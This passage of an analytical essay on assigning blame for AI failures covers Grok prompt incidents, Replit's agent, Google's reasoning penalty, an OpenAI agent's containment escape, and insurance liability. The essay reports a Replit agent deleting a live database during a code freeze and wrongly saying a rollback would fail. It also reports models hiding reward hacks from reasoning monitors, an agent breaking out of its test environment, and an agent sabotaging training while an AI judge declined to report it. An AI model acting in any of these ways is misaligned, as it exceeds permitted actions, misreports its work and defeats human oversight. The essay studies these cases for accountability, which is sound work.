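The May case is mostly a deployment failure. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* quotes xAI's statement that someone had changed the prompt to direct Grok "to provide a specific response on a political topic". A better model might well have followed the same instruction. The company didn't say who had made the change, but Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that it admitted someone had got around its review process for prompts.

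By then xAI had reason to know about this weakness. In the February case, xAI's Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who "hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" and wished the person had asked for confirmation first, VentureBeat reported. A former xAI engineer asked publicly whether people could change Grok's prompt without review. One unapproved change might be the fault of the person who made it, but after a second within months, more of the blame belongs to the company for how it controls its prompts. After the May incident, xAI promised further checks and began publishing Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to IT-Online.

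The July case is harder. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update at about 11 p.m. on 7 July restored a set of old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. xAI ran ablations, experiments in which engineers remove one part at a time and see whether the behavior stops, and identified three lines in the instructions as responsible. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and be engaging. With these lines in place, Grok tended to echo any extremist views already in the thread.

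In its apology, quoted by iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model". The experiments are a good version of the better-deployment test, and they show that the instructions were a but-for cause, but they don't rule out the model as another cause. For that, xAI would have had to give the same three lines to other models and get similar posts. None of the lines mentions Hitler, and it is quite possible that another model would have been rude without praising him.

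Musk blamed both the model and its deployment. He said at first that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", and then blamed "a system prompt regression", as PC Gamer reported. On 12 July he wrote that he had spent hours working on the system prompt but that "there is too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", according to Maginative (2025). That post was about how hard it is to keep Grok away from both political extremes, so it may not describe the events of 8 July. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model played no part in them. Both explanations can be true if the old instructions triggered a tendency the model already had.

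The result of the specification test depends on which specification is used. Grok departed from what xAI called its "core values" but followed written instructions that xAI's own software had supplied. An investigator therefore needs every version of the instructions, with dates and the names of those who approved them. A specification can also make a questionable output look correct. On 8 July, Fortune (2025) reported that Grok's prompt had recently gained an instruction to assume that some media information is biased. An answer that dismissed reliable reporting for that reason might comply with the prompt.

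In the Grok 4 case, xAI blamed the model. It explained that when a user asked Grok 4 "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinion, and then searched for what xAI or Musk had said "to align itself with the company" (reproduced in Willison, 2025). xAI had not officially instructed Grok 4 to do this, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk's views* (2025). In the revised prompt, xAI wrote that this was not the policy it wanted, and that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". Until the fix was ready, xAI relied on the new prompt.

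Like OpenAI, xAI was using instructions to compensate for a fault in a model. An investigator therefore can't assume that the fault was in the part the company changed to fix it. Companies often change the prompt first because that takes minutes, while retraining takes far longer.

### The Replit agent

Replit sells an agent that writes and runs code for its users. In July 2025, the agent deleted a live database during a 12-day experiment by Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr.AI. The deletion happened during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent also wrongly said a rollback would not work. Lemkin recovered the data by hand.

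When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent answered that it had "panicked instead of thinking", according to Tom's Hardware. It also rated the scale of the catastrophe at 95 out of 100. Neither answer is much use as evidence, because a language model can produce a plausible reason for almost anything when asked, and this agent had just been wrong about whether the data could be recovered.

A better model would not have broken the freeze, so the model was a but-for cause. But Replit could have kept the agent away from live data. After the incident, its chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that Replit had begun to separate development databases from live ones automatically, to "prevent this categorically". With that separation, the same mistake by the same agent would have destroyed only a development database. This is a fair comparison for the better-deployment test because Replit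 began introducing the change over a weekend, and programmers had been separating the two kinds of database for decades.

Masad seems to have seen it the same way. In the post reproduced by NDTV (2025), he called the deletion "Unacceptable and should never be possible". That is a standard for Replit's engineering, and a model can't meet it by behaving well most of the time. He also promised a refund, a full investigation, and a mode in which the agent could plan but not change the code. The promise of this mode suggests that users previously had no way to enforce a freeze and could only tell the agent about it.

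It remains unclear what kind of fault the model had. The agent may have made a capability error by losing track of the freeze or failing to see that its command would violate it. Or it may have favored finishing a task over obeying the instruction, which would be an alignment failure. Replit could investigate by recreating the situation many times on copies of the database and, in some runs, asking the agent beforehand whether the command was allowed during a freeze. If the agent reliably answered no in those runs but ran the command anyway in the others, a capability error would be less likely.

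### Google's misdirected penalty

OpenAI's, xAI's and Replit's mistakes all reached users. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), Google describes one that didn't. During a training run, it accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's written reasoning, the text the model produces while working toward an answer. Reward hacking means taking shortcuts, such as altering the tests a program has to pass instead of fixing the program. Developers read the reasoning partly to catch this.

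Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small training run that did not contribute to any production model. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

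If the signs of hacking in the solutions roughly track the number of hacks, combining these figures gives the following approximate numbers for every 100 hacks at the start of training.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

The model was hacking more often, and unmentioned hacks had become about four times as common. Yet someone searching its reasoning for suspicious words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half. In a comparable run where Google removed the reasoning from view, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the misapplied penalty made the model mention its hacks less often.

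Google's staff made a mistake that produced a model that was worse aligned and harder to monitor, before any question of release came up. This was an alignment failure rather than a deployment failure, and Google's staff were responsible for it. If Google had released a model from this run and relied on the model's reasoning to catch shortcuts, it would have added a deployment failure to the alignment failure.

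The result also affects how an investigator should use a model's reasoning. Suppose the invented insurer's tool writes "no medical certificate attached" beside a refusal. If the certificate is in the file, the reason is wrong. Even if the certificate is missing, that may not be why the tool recommended refusal, especially if the developer trained it to give reasons that reviewers liked. A safer test is to change one fact in the claim, such as the amount, and see whether the recommendation changes while the stated reason stays the same.

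### Dividing the insurer's wrong refusals

At OpenAI and Replit, either a better model or a better deployment would have prevented most of the harm. For the invented insurer, we can calculate how much each would have prevented. Suppose repairing the tool would cut its wrong recommendations from 400 a year to 100, and an effective human check would catch 80% of them instead of 25%. Without either repair, 300 wrong refusals a year would reach customers. Repairing only the tool would reduce that to 75, repairing only the check would reduce it to 80, and repairing both would reduce it to 20.

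| | Present check (catches 25%) | Effective check (catches 80%) |
|---|---|---|
| Present tool (400 errors) | 300 | 80 |
| Repaired tool (100 errors) | 75 | 20 |

Repairing only the tool would prevent 300 − 75 = 225 wrong refusals, and repairing only the check would prevent 300 − 80 = 220. These add up to 445, although only 300 wrong refusals happened and both repairs together would prevent 300 − 20 = 280.

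The sum is too large because it counts 165 customers twice (225 + 220 − 280), those whom either repair alone would have saved. Another 60 needed the repaired tool, 55 needed the effective check, and 20 would have lost their money anyway. For each of the 165, both faults are but-for causes of the loss. If one of them complains, the insurer can truthfully say that she would have been paid if the tool had worked properly, and the developer can truthfully say the same about the adjuster.

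Any division of the 280 has to do something with those 165. An investigator who starts with the tool credits it with 225 and leaves 55 for the check. Starting with the check gives it 220 and leaves 60 for the tool. Since neither order is more correct than the other, a reasonable solution is to average them:

tool: (225 + 60) ÷ 2 = 142.5

check: (220 + 55) ÷ 2 = 137.5

The result is called the Shapley value, after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who published it in 1953 as a way to divide the gains from cooperation. With more than two causes, the investigator averages over every possible order. Shapley proved that only this method meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, a factor that never makes a difference gets nothing, two interchangeable factors get equal shares, and the shares for two separate batches of claims can be added together. In this case, the method means splitting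 the 165 equally.

The figures depend on what counts as a repair, so they are less objective than they look. If an effective check means one that catches 95% of errors, then 20 wrong refusals would remain with the present tool and five with the repaired one. That change in definition alone lowers the tool's share to 120 and raises the check's to 175. The developer's lawyers would presumably argue for the 95% standard, and the insurer's for a lower one. The seeded files can help set the standard, since they can show what catch rate ordinary adjusters reach when they have enough time.

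The calculation also assumes that adjusters would catch the repaired tool's errors as easily as the present tool's, which may be too optimistic. If the developer fixes the misread dates but leaves the misapplied exclusions, the remaining errors will be the ones adjusters find hardest to catch. An effective check might then catch only 40% of them, leaving 60 wrong refusals after both repairs instead of 20.

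Even with the right figures, the Shapley value divides causation, not blame. Suppose the developer had warned the insurer in writing that the tool misapplied exclusions, and the insurer's managers cut the time for each review anyway. The managers would deserve more blame than if the developer had hidden the problem, but the table would be the same. It would also be the same whether an effective check cost the insurer £10,000 a year or £10 million. The tool and the check get nearly equal shares because the two repairs would have prevented nearly equal numbers of refusals, but this doesn't show that the people responsible for them behaved equally badly.

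The developer isn't automatically to blame for the tool's 142.5 either. If the insurer had asked for a tool that kept payouts low, and the developer had trained it to do that, the insurer would be partly to blame for the tool's share as well as for its own check.

### Whether the distinction is worth making

Some people think the line between model and deployment faults is in the wrong place or not worth drawing. One view is that an organization always chooses whether to release a model, so any harm from a released model is a deployment failure. The Hamm judges came close to this view when they held Aesthetify responsible for its chatbot's answers because it had decided to run the chatbot. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defended a related view, mainly about misuse, in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). They argued that, with few exceptions, nobody can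 judge whether a model is safe without knowing where and how people will use it.

Under this view, nobody can escape responsibility by blaming software, and it works well for deciding who has to answer to the customer. But it is close to useless for deciding what to repair, because it amounts to the better-deployment test with "never released" as the comparison. The invented insurer would learn that it was at fault for all 300 wrong refusals, but not that a repaired tool could prevent 225 of them. The view also doesn't distinguish a deployer that tested carefully and was unlucky from one that didn't test at all.

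The opposing view is that deployers cannot see or repair some faults in the models they buy. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford warned that systems built on a general-purpose model inherit its defects. An insurer that rents access to such a model can see its answers, but usually not its training data or reward signals. Even the developer may miss a fault. In the second *International AI Safety Report* (2026), Bengio, Clare and colleagues write that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

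This is convincing for faults that are rare or appear only outside tests. It is much less convincing for the insurer, because a deployer can often see a fault's effects even when it can't see the fault. The insurer could not have found out why its tool made 400 errors, but it could have estimated their number by rechecking a sample of files. It could also have prevented most of the harm with a better check, without access to the model.

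In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, argues that safety is a property of a whole system, including its managers and regulators. She rejects the search for a faulty part because accidents can happen even when every part works as its designers specified. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The software probably registered the jolt of the spacecraft's legs unfolding as a landing and shut down the engines too early. The legs and the software both worked as designed, but nobody had properly considered how one would affect the other.

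Something similar could have happened at the insurer. The developer may have accepted a tool that made 400 errors because the insurer said that adjusters would review every refusal. The insurer may have cut review times because the developer advertised 96% accuracy. Each would then have had a sensible reason to rely on the other as a safeguard. The four tests would reveal a fault in the tool and a fault in the check, but not that each had helped to cause the other. Even with a better model or more adjusters, the two companies would have to tell each other what they were assuming to prevent a repeat.

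Leveson's approach is the best of the three for preventing the next accident. It is less helpful to a court, which has to decide which person or organization pays the customers and can't hold a system liable. Leveson regards blame as an obstacle to safety because people who fear it have reasons to hide what happened. That is a good argument for keeping the technical investigation separate from the lawsuit, but the lawsuit is still needed.

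### Tools that do not work

All of this assumes that the tool works at least moderately well. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, argue that policymakers and critics too often take this for granted. They collected cases of deployed systems that failed and sorted the causes into impossible tasks, engineering mistakes, failures after deployment, and false or exaggerated claims about what a system could do. They advise asking whether a product works before debating whether its goals are ethical.

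The better-model test doesn't work for an impossible task, such as identifying criminals by their faces, because there is no better model to imagine. A human check doesn't help much either. Suppose the invented insurer buys a feature meant to detect fraud from a claim's writing style, but writing style has nothing to do with honesty. Of 10,000 claims, 200 are fraudulent, and the feature flags 1,000. On average, 20 of the flagged claims will be fraudulent, the same 2% rate as among all claims. An adjuster could investigate each flagged claim from scratch and clear the honest customers, but she would find as much fraud by picking 1,000 claims at random.

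The fault lies with the developer for selling this feature and with the insurer for buying it without checking, which the insurer could have done by comparing the flagged claims with a random sample. Calling the feature misaligned would wrongly suggest that it could detect fraud but was pursuing some other goal. "Capability error" is also the wrong term because it would suggest that more training might help, when the only useful repair is to stop using the feature.

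## Test the excuses offered for the harm

The invented insurer and the tool's developer will each have excuses for the 300 wrong refusals, and some may be good. But even a good excuse may clear a company of blame and leave it legally liable, or defeat a lawsuit and leave the company with a duty to explain what happened. An investigator should therefore work out what each excuse would settle if it were true.

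### "The system acted by itself"

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines undermine the traditional practice of holding the manufacturer or operator responsible for what a machine does. That practice seems fair if they can predict the machine's behavior, but a machine that learns may follow rules that no person wrote. If its makers and operators cannot, even in principle, predict what it will do, Matthias reasoned, they cannot be morally responsible or liable for it. He thought it unrealistic to give up such machines, so he concluded that society faces a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

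The argument is strongest for a system that changes while in use. Suppose the claims tool updated itself every night and in June began refusing claims from people with two surnames. An engineer who had tested it carefully in January would have a good defense against blame.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that there are several gaps with different causes.

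| Gap | What is missing | Example at an insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone whom it would be fair to blame | Nobody intended or could have foreseen the wrong refusal |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their own actions | An adjuster can't say why she refused a claim, except that the tool recommended it |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain a decision to citizens | A state-run insurer can't tell the public why refusals have risen |
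| Active responsibility | People who know what they should prevent, and are able and motivated to prevent it | Nobody has the job of measuring the tool's errors |

The excuse usually concerns only the first gap. An insurer can close the last gap before anyone loses money by giving someone the job. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose "meaningful human control", which means designing people and machines together so that the whole system responds to human reasons and someone understands it well enough to take responsibility for it.

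In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard (2021) denies that the gap exists. He argues that holding someone responsible covers several practices, such as judging their character, asking for their reasons and imposing consequences, and that these are flexible enough to cope with new technology. He thinks they can even extend to machines. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, disagrees about machines, arguing that engineers can retrain a model or switch it off, but that this prospect does not restrain the model as the threat of sanctions restrains an employee, because the model has no career or reputation to lose. DeBardeleben is more convincing here, since retraining the claims tool would give a wrongly refused customer neither an explanation nor her money. But the customer can demand both from the insurer, which supports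 Tigard's larger point that existing practices can cope.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing an AI agent's hacking skills when the agent escaped from its test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability. While looking for solutions to the test, it broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions that the agent took over several days without a person directing each one. DeBardeleben objects to saying the model "went rogue", because it was still pursuing the objective OpenAI had given it. OpenAI had told it to attempt advanced hacking, made it less likely to refuse, and relied on containment that failed.

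Nobody could have predicted those 17,600 actions, but people could have predicted that an agent ordered to break into computers might break into a real one if the containment failed. Matthias's argument works only if people can foresee neither the particular act nor the general kind of harm, and they can often foresee the general kind.

The same is true of the invented insurer. Nobody could have named the 400 customers in advance, but if the insurer had rechecked 500 of the tool's recommended refusals during a trial, it would have found about 100 wrong ones, which implies roughly 335 to 475 wrong refusals a year. The engineer's defense in the surname example is better, although it weakens once the first complaints arrive. Even a good defense against blame may not help in court, because laws such as California's AB 316 rule this excuse out.

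### "Too many people were involved"

Helen Nissenbaum's *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996) describes four barriers to holding anyone accountable for harm done with computers. Many people contribute to a system, people regard bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and software companies claim ownership of their products while denying liability for them.

One of her examples is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. The manufacturer had left out some of the hardware safety devices used in earlier models and relied on software instead. The software had bugs, and operators had grown used to error messages that explained almost nothing. Several patients died, although nobody had meant to hurt them.

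This excuse has some merit, because it would be unfair to blame one person for the whole harm if a dozen people each made a small, understandable mistake. But several of the people who contributed to a harm can still be at fault, and Nissenbaum feared that organizations would treat the difficulty of finding them as a reason not to look.

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship in which someone has to explain and justify their conduct to a forum, such as a court, regulator or parliament. The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the person or organization may face consequences. Nobody needs to have identified the culprit beforehand.

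Bovens describes four ways for a forum to deal with the problem of many hands. It can hold to account the organization as a whole, the person at the top, every member of a group, or each individual according to their own part. Holding the organization to account is enough for a customer of the invented insurer, who can ask it for an explanation and payment without knowing whether an engineer, a manager or an adjuster made the decisive mistake. Judging each individual by their own part is fairer for disciplining staff, because a manager who halves the time for each review and an adjuster who then misses an error have done different things.

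By this definition, publishing an explanation is not accountability. OpenAI's account of its sycophantic update was unusually candid, but the company chose which questions to answer, and publishing it did not expose the company to any penalty. Air Canada, by contrast, had to answer to a tribunal, which counted the airline's missing evidence against it.

### "Software always has errors"

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, made this argument in Italy. In April 2025 the country's competition authority (AGCM) opened an investigation into whether the company told users clearly enough that its chatbot could produce false information. DeepSeek replied that no AI company had found a way to eliminate hallucinations, only to reduce them. AGCM (2025) accepted that current technology cannot eliminate them entirely, but it closed the case only after DeepSeek had committed to clearer warnings and to measures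 that should reduce hallucinations, including better filtering of its training data.

The authority was right to separate the two points, because a company that can't eliminate errors may still be able to reduce them. But the commitment is hard to enforce. According to PPC Land's *Italy forces DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI to warn users about hallucinations* (2026), DeepSeek must report that it has taken the measures, but not that its error rate has fallen.

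Nissenbaum also accepted that software will contain bugs, but she objected to treating them as no one's fault. She wanted clearer standards of care, so that a court could distinguish errors that good practice would have prevented from those it would not have. For software sold to consumers, she favored strict liability.

Even with both the tool and the human check repaired, 20 wrong refusals a year would still reach the invented insurer's customers, so the excuse that errors are inevitable covers at most 20 of the 300. A developer that uses this excuse should be able to show what error rate it considered unavoidable, and why.

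### "A person approved it"

An insurer might argue that its tool only gives advice, and that any mistake was the fault of the trained adjuster who made the decision and had the authority to disagree. This would be a good argument if adjusters reliably caught errors, as some laws and policies assume.

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect, which fits the experiments on automation bias. He also argued that the policies do harm, because the promise of oversight makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed tool, and when the tool fails, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who was supposed to catch the error.

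*State v. Loomis*, a 2016 sentencing case, shows how people's freedom to disagree with a disputed tool can be used to justify it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. Eric Loomis had objected that he couldn't examine how COMPAS calculated his score because the company kept its method secret. The court answered partly that the score could not determine the sentence and that judges were free to disagree with it. It also required written warnings about the tool's limits. Neither safeguard would help much if judges gave the score more weight than they realized.

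Green proposes that an agency should instead have to justify using an algorithm before it does so, and show evidence that people can oversee the algorithm in the way the agency proposes. The public could then review that justification and reject the tool.

There is still a good case for requiring human review. The invented insurer's adjusters catch only 100 of the 400 wrong refusals, but without them all 400 would reach customers. A person can also listen to a customer whose circumstances do not fit the form. A legal right to human involvement gives people something to enforce, as it did for the drivers who challenged Uber in Amsterdam. Green's evidence is a stronger argument against relying on untested oversight than against having oversight.

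The best solution is to keep the requirement but make the organization prove that the review works. The insurer should have to show what share of wrong refusals its adjusters catch before it can use their approval as a defense. If they catch only 25%, an adjuster's approval is weak evidence that a refusal was right, and it does little to show whether the adjuster or her employer was at fault.

### "The user was warned"

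This excuse has worked in court at least once. Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT told the journalist Frederick Riehl that Walters had been accused of embezzling from the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. Riehl had asked for a summary of a real lawsuit in which the foundation was the plaintiff. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) recounts that ChatGPT summarized the complaint accurately when Riehl pasted in parts of it. When he supplied only a link, ChatGPT first answered that it couldn't open the document, then invented the accusation after he tried repeatedly.

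On 19 May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason of a Georgia state court ruled for OpenAI on three grounds. She found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the accusation as fact, that Walters had not shown OpenAI to be at fault, and that Walters, by his own admission, had suffered no damage. According to AEI, a think tank, Cason based the first finding on OpenAI's repeated disclaimers as well as ChatGPT's specific warnings that it could not read the link and had no information from the period of the lawsuit. Riehl also knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up, and he established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

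Walters argued that people expect facts from a product offered as a research tool, according to Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*. He also argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing it would make mistakes. Cason replied that this would amount to strict liability, because any developer that operated a language model would be liable for its errors, no matter how careful the developer was.

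OpenAI won on negligence partly because Walters brought so little evidence. He did not show what a careful company would have done, and he did not rebut OpenAI's expert, who called its efforts to avoid errors industry-leading. Goldman (2025), in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, concludes that we can learn only a limited amount about AI companies' liability from a case this weak. He also points out that OpenAI is so dominant that it more or less sets the industry standard courts will hold it to.

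Riehl was also an unusual reader, because he had a copy of the complaint and sat on the foundation's board. An employer who asked a chatbot about a job applicant might see the same disclaimer, read that the applicant had embezzled money, and interview someone else. The applicant would never have seen the disclaimer and might never find out why she was rejected. In *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, Tedone (2026) expects that as people come to trust AI more, they will take its answers as fact whatever the disclaimers say.

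Google offered a similar defense before LG München I, the Munich court that ruled against it in 2026. It argued that users could check its AI Overview against the linked pages and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges answered that a statement's author usually remains liable even if readers could disprove it with further research. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper front pages, since many people read only the headline. The overview made sense on its own, and began by answering "yes" to a search about whether the publisher ran scams. The judges added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to treat it as unreliable and check every link.

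The judges found that the overview contained no indication that it might be unreliable, so they did not reject a visible disclaimer. A clear warning beside the overview might have changed the result, although a vague one probably would not have, given what they wrote about checking.

The Munich and Georgia rulings also conflict less than they seem to. Walters had to prove at least negligence, while the German publishers wanted an order to stop the statements, which did not require proof that Google was at fault. Google had also received a complaint and, according to the Munich court, failed to check the overview against its sources, whereas Walters never asked OpenAI for a correction.

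Four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court took a more favorable view of AI Overviews in a trademark case. Google's summaries had directed users to cheaper imitations of a company's perfumes. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) explains that the judges found users would see the text as a summary of other websites rather than Google's own advertising. Each statement had a supporting link and largely matched the ordinary search results, whereas the Munich overview made connections that appeared in none of its sources. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) prefers the Berlin approach and warns that treating every summary as the search company's own statement could lead to excessive removal of content. But a link is a useful warning only if the linked page supports the summary.

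Italy's regulator, AGCM, has looked more closely at the wording of warnings. Before AGCM investigated DeepSeek, the company's chat page carried the notice "Generated by AI, for reference only", in English even when users wrote in Italian. DeepSeek argued that this was enough. Its new notice tells users in Italian to always check the answers because they may contain inaccuracies. The notice appears permanently below the chat box and also on the registration page. Answers to medical, legal and financial questions carry an additional warning. AGCM considered the new notice clearer and approved of the word "always" and the reference to inaccuracies.

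AGCM also obtained warnings from the French company Mistral and the Turkish operator of the chatbot service NOVA AI. It closed all three cases without finding that the companies had broken the law (*The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on "hallucination" risks*, 2026). The decisions are therefore better evidence of what this regulator wants than of what the law requires. They also don't show that people who see the new warnings check the answers.

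### When a disclaimer corrects a promise

A disclaimer corrects a promise if a reasonable customer who sees both ends up with one accurate belief in time to act on it. It merely contradicts the promise if the two cannot both be true, or if following the warning would mean giving up the promised benefit. The Munich judges' remark about checking every link concerns this loss of the benefit. The table applies the distinction to the invented insurer's promise that "a trained adjuster reviews every refusal".

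| Additional wording | Where it appears | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "Software alone decides claims under £200. You can ask an adjuster to look again." | Beside the promise, before purchase | Corrects the promise, if it is accurate, although removing "every" would be simpler |
| "Our systems may make mistakes." | In the policy terms | Does not correct it, because customers would expect the adjuster to find the mistakes |
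| "We do not guarantee that a person will review your claim." | In the policy terms | Contradicts it |
| "No adjuster has reviewed this decision. Reply to this letter if you want a review." | In the refusal letter | Corrects it for the decision whether to appeal, but too late for the choice of insurer |

A warning also has to reach someone who can use it. If the developer warns the insurer that the tool misapplies policy exclusions, the insurer can test for that, but the customer never sees the warning. If the insurer tells the customer to check the decision, she needs the reason for the refusal and the relevant policy clause, because a notice that "AI can make mistakes" gives her nothing to check.

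Even an excellent warning would not protect every customer. Without the false statement about an adjuster, 90 of the 300 wrongly refused customers would have appealed and won. Suppose a clear warning and an easy appeal form raised that to 150. The other 150 would still lose money the insurer owed them. Some would not open the letter, and others would be too ill or too busy to appeal. The insurer could truthfully say it had warned all of them, but it would have made customers do the checking it had promised to do itself.

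### "The company is liable anyway"

Companies offer this excuse before any harm occurs, when someone asks why a system has so much freedom to act. The company answers that it will pay for any damage, so nobody else needs to worry about how it controls the system. The idea behind this is sensible. When a plane crashes on autopilot, we hold the manufacturer and the airline responsible rather than the autopilot, and we expect that to make them careful.

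DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, agrees that organizations should be liable, but argues that liability does not replace control over what a system is allowed to do. His example is an agent assigned to rescue a failed physics simulation. It could get the simulation to finish by loosening a numerical tolerance or dropping a diagnostic check, which would hide the problem the scientists need to see. Unlike a scientist tempted to do this, the agent is not restrained by knowing that it could damage its career. The laboratory's liability will not stop the agent unless someone has turned that liability into limits on the agent before it acts.

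He recommends ordinary engineering limits. An agent should have only the permissions its task requires, and should test changes where they can do no damage. Sensitive actions should need separate approval, engineers should be able to reverse them, and the system should keep a record that nobody can alter. He thinks a read-only assistant needs far fewer controls than an agent that can change records.

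Liability also influences a company only if victims find out and complain. Suppose each wrongly refused claim at the invented insurer is worth £500. The 300 wrong refusals save the insurer £150,000 a year. The 30 customers who win their appeals recover £15,000, and the insurer keeps the other £135,000. Unless a regulator or a group lawsuit recovers money for the remaining 270 customers, the insurer has a financial reason not to improve its check.

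As a direct control, the insurer could prevent the tool from issuing any refusal until an adjuster had opened the medical certificate and recorded her own reason. This would stop refusals from going out without review, whether or not the customer complained, although the adjuster could still make a bad decision.

The insurer might prefer to have a second AI model approve the refusals because that would be cheaper. DeBardeleben agrees that whatever proposes an action should not be its only reviewer, but warns that two models can share the same blind spot. He cites simulated experiments by the AI company Anthropic in which an agent sabotaged a training run it opposed, and an AI judge declined to report the sabotage because it shared the agent's objection. A second copy of the claims tool would probably misapply the same policy exclusions as the first.

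## Divide liability among developer, deployer, user and victim

If none of the excuses works, a court has to decide who pays and how much. That depends on how it divides the fault and on rules that vary from place to place, such as those for cases where the victim was also careless or a defendant has no money.

### Turning percentages into money

Suppose the invented insurer's 300 wrongly refused customers all sue before any of them appeals. They have lost £500 each, or £150,000 in total. The court finds the insurer 60% at fault for its poor human check, the developer 30% at fault for the tool's errors, and the customers 10% at fault because they all sent blurred photographs of their medical certificates. These shares differ from the nearly equal Shapley shares because a court also considers how badly each party behaved.

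Under comparative fault, the court reduces the victims' compensation by their own share of the fault. The customers therefore recover £135,000 (90% of £150,000), or £450 each. A court assesses each victim's conduct separately, so a customer who had sent a clear scan would recover the full £500. In many US states, a victim who bears more than about half the fault gets nothing.

Under an older and much harsher rule, contributory negligence, a victim who was at all at fault recovers nothing, so the blurred photographs would cost the customers the whole £150,000. Four US states and Washington, DC, still use this rule in most negligence cases, though English lawyers now use the same phrase for a partial reduction. The older rule gives customers a strong reason to be careful, but it also gives the insurer a reason to spend money looking for customers' mistakes instead of fixing its own.

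Courts also need a rule for how the customers collect the £135,000. Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share, so the insurer pays £90,000 and the developer £45,000. Under joint and several liability, the customers can collect the whole £135,000 from either company, but no more than that in total. A company that pays more than its share can try to recover the excess from the other.

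| Rule | Insurer pays | Developer pays | Loss left with customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative fault with several liability | £90,000 | £45,000 | £15,000 |
| Comparative fault with joint and several liability | Up to £135,000 | Up to £135,000 | £15,000 |
| Contributory negligence | £0 | £0 | £150,000 |

The choice between several and joint liability matters little to customers while both companies can pay. If the developer is bankrupt, customers collect only £90,000 under several liability, but under joint and several liability they still collect £135,000 from the insurer. The insurer will probably never recover the developer's £45,000, so it has a good reason to check a developer's finances and insurance before buying its tool. The usual objection to joint and several liability is that a company with a small share of the fault may have to pay for nearly everything because it has the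 money. Several liability avoids this, but it gives each defendant more reason to blame others, including companies that no longer exist.

The insurer's 60% includes any fault of its adjusters. An employer is generally liable for mistakes that employees make in the course of their work, even if it trained and supervised them well. This gives the insurer a reason to supervise its adjusters properly. But the rule usually doesn't cover independent contractors, so an insurer might be tempted to send its reviews to an outside firm.

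Under strict product liability, a manufacturer that sells a defective product is liable for the injuries the defect causes, however careful it was. This gives it a reason to look for defects that ordinary care would miss. Strict liability is closer to negligence when the defect is in the product's design, because courts often call a design defective if its risks outweigh its benefits, which is close to asking whether a careful company would have chosen it. US courts disagree about when software counts as a product.

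The insurer's customers might never need these percentages, which matter more when someone is physically hurt. Their easiest claim is for the money the policy promised, and courts generally don't reduce a contract debt because the customer was careless. Each customer could recover the full £500 from the insurer, which could then pursue the developer under the contract between them. Customers would find it harder to sue the developer directly for negligence, because many courts won't compensate a purely financial loss when the victim has no contract with the defendant.

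### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver must keep paying attention. McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it, with his foot still on the accelerator. The car went through a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. According to a pretrial order of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, the Tahoe then struck and killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

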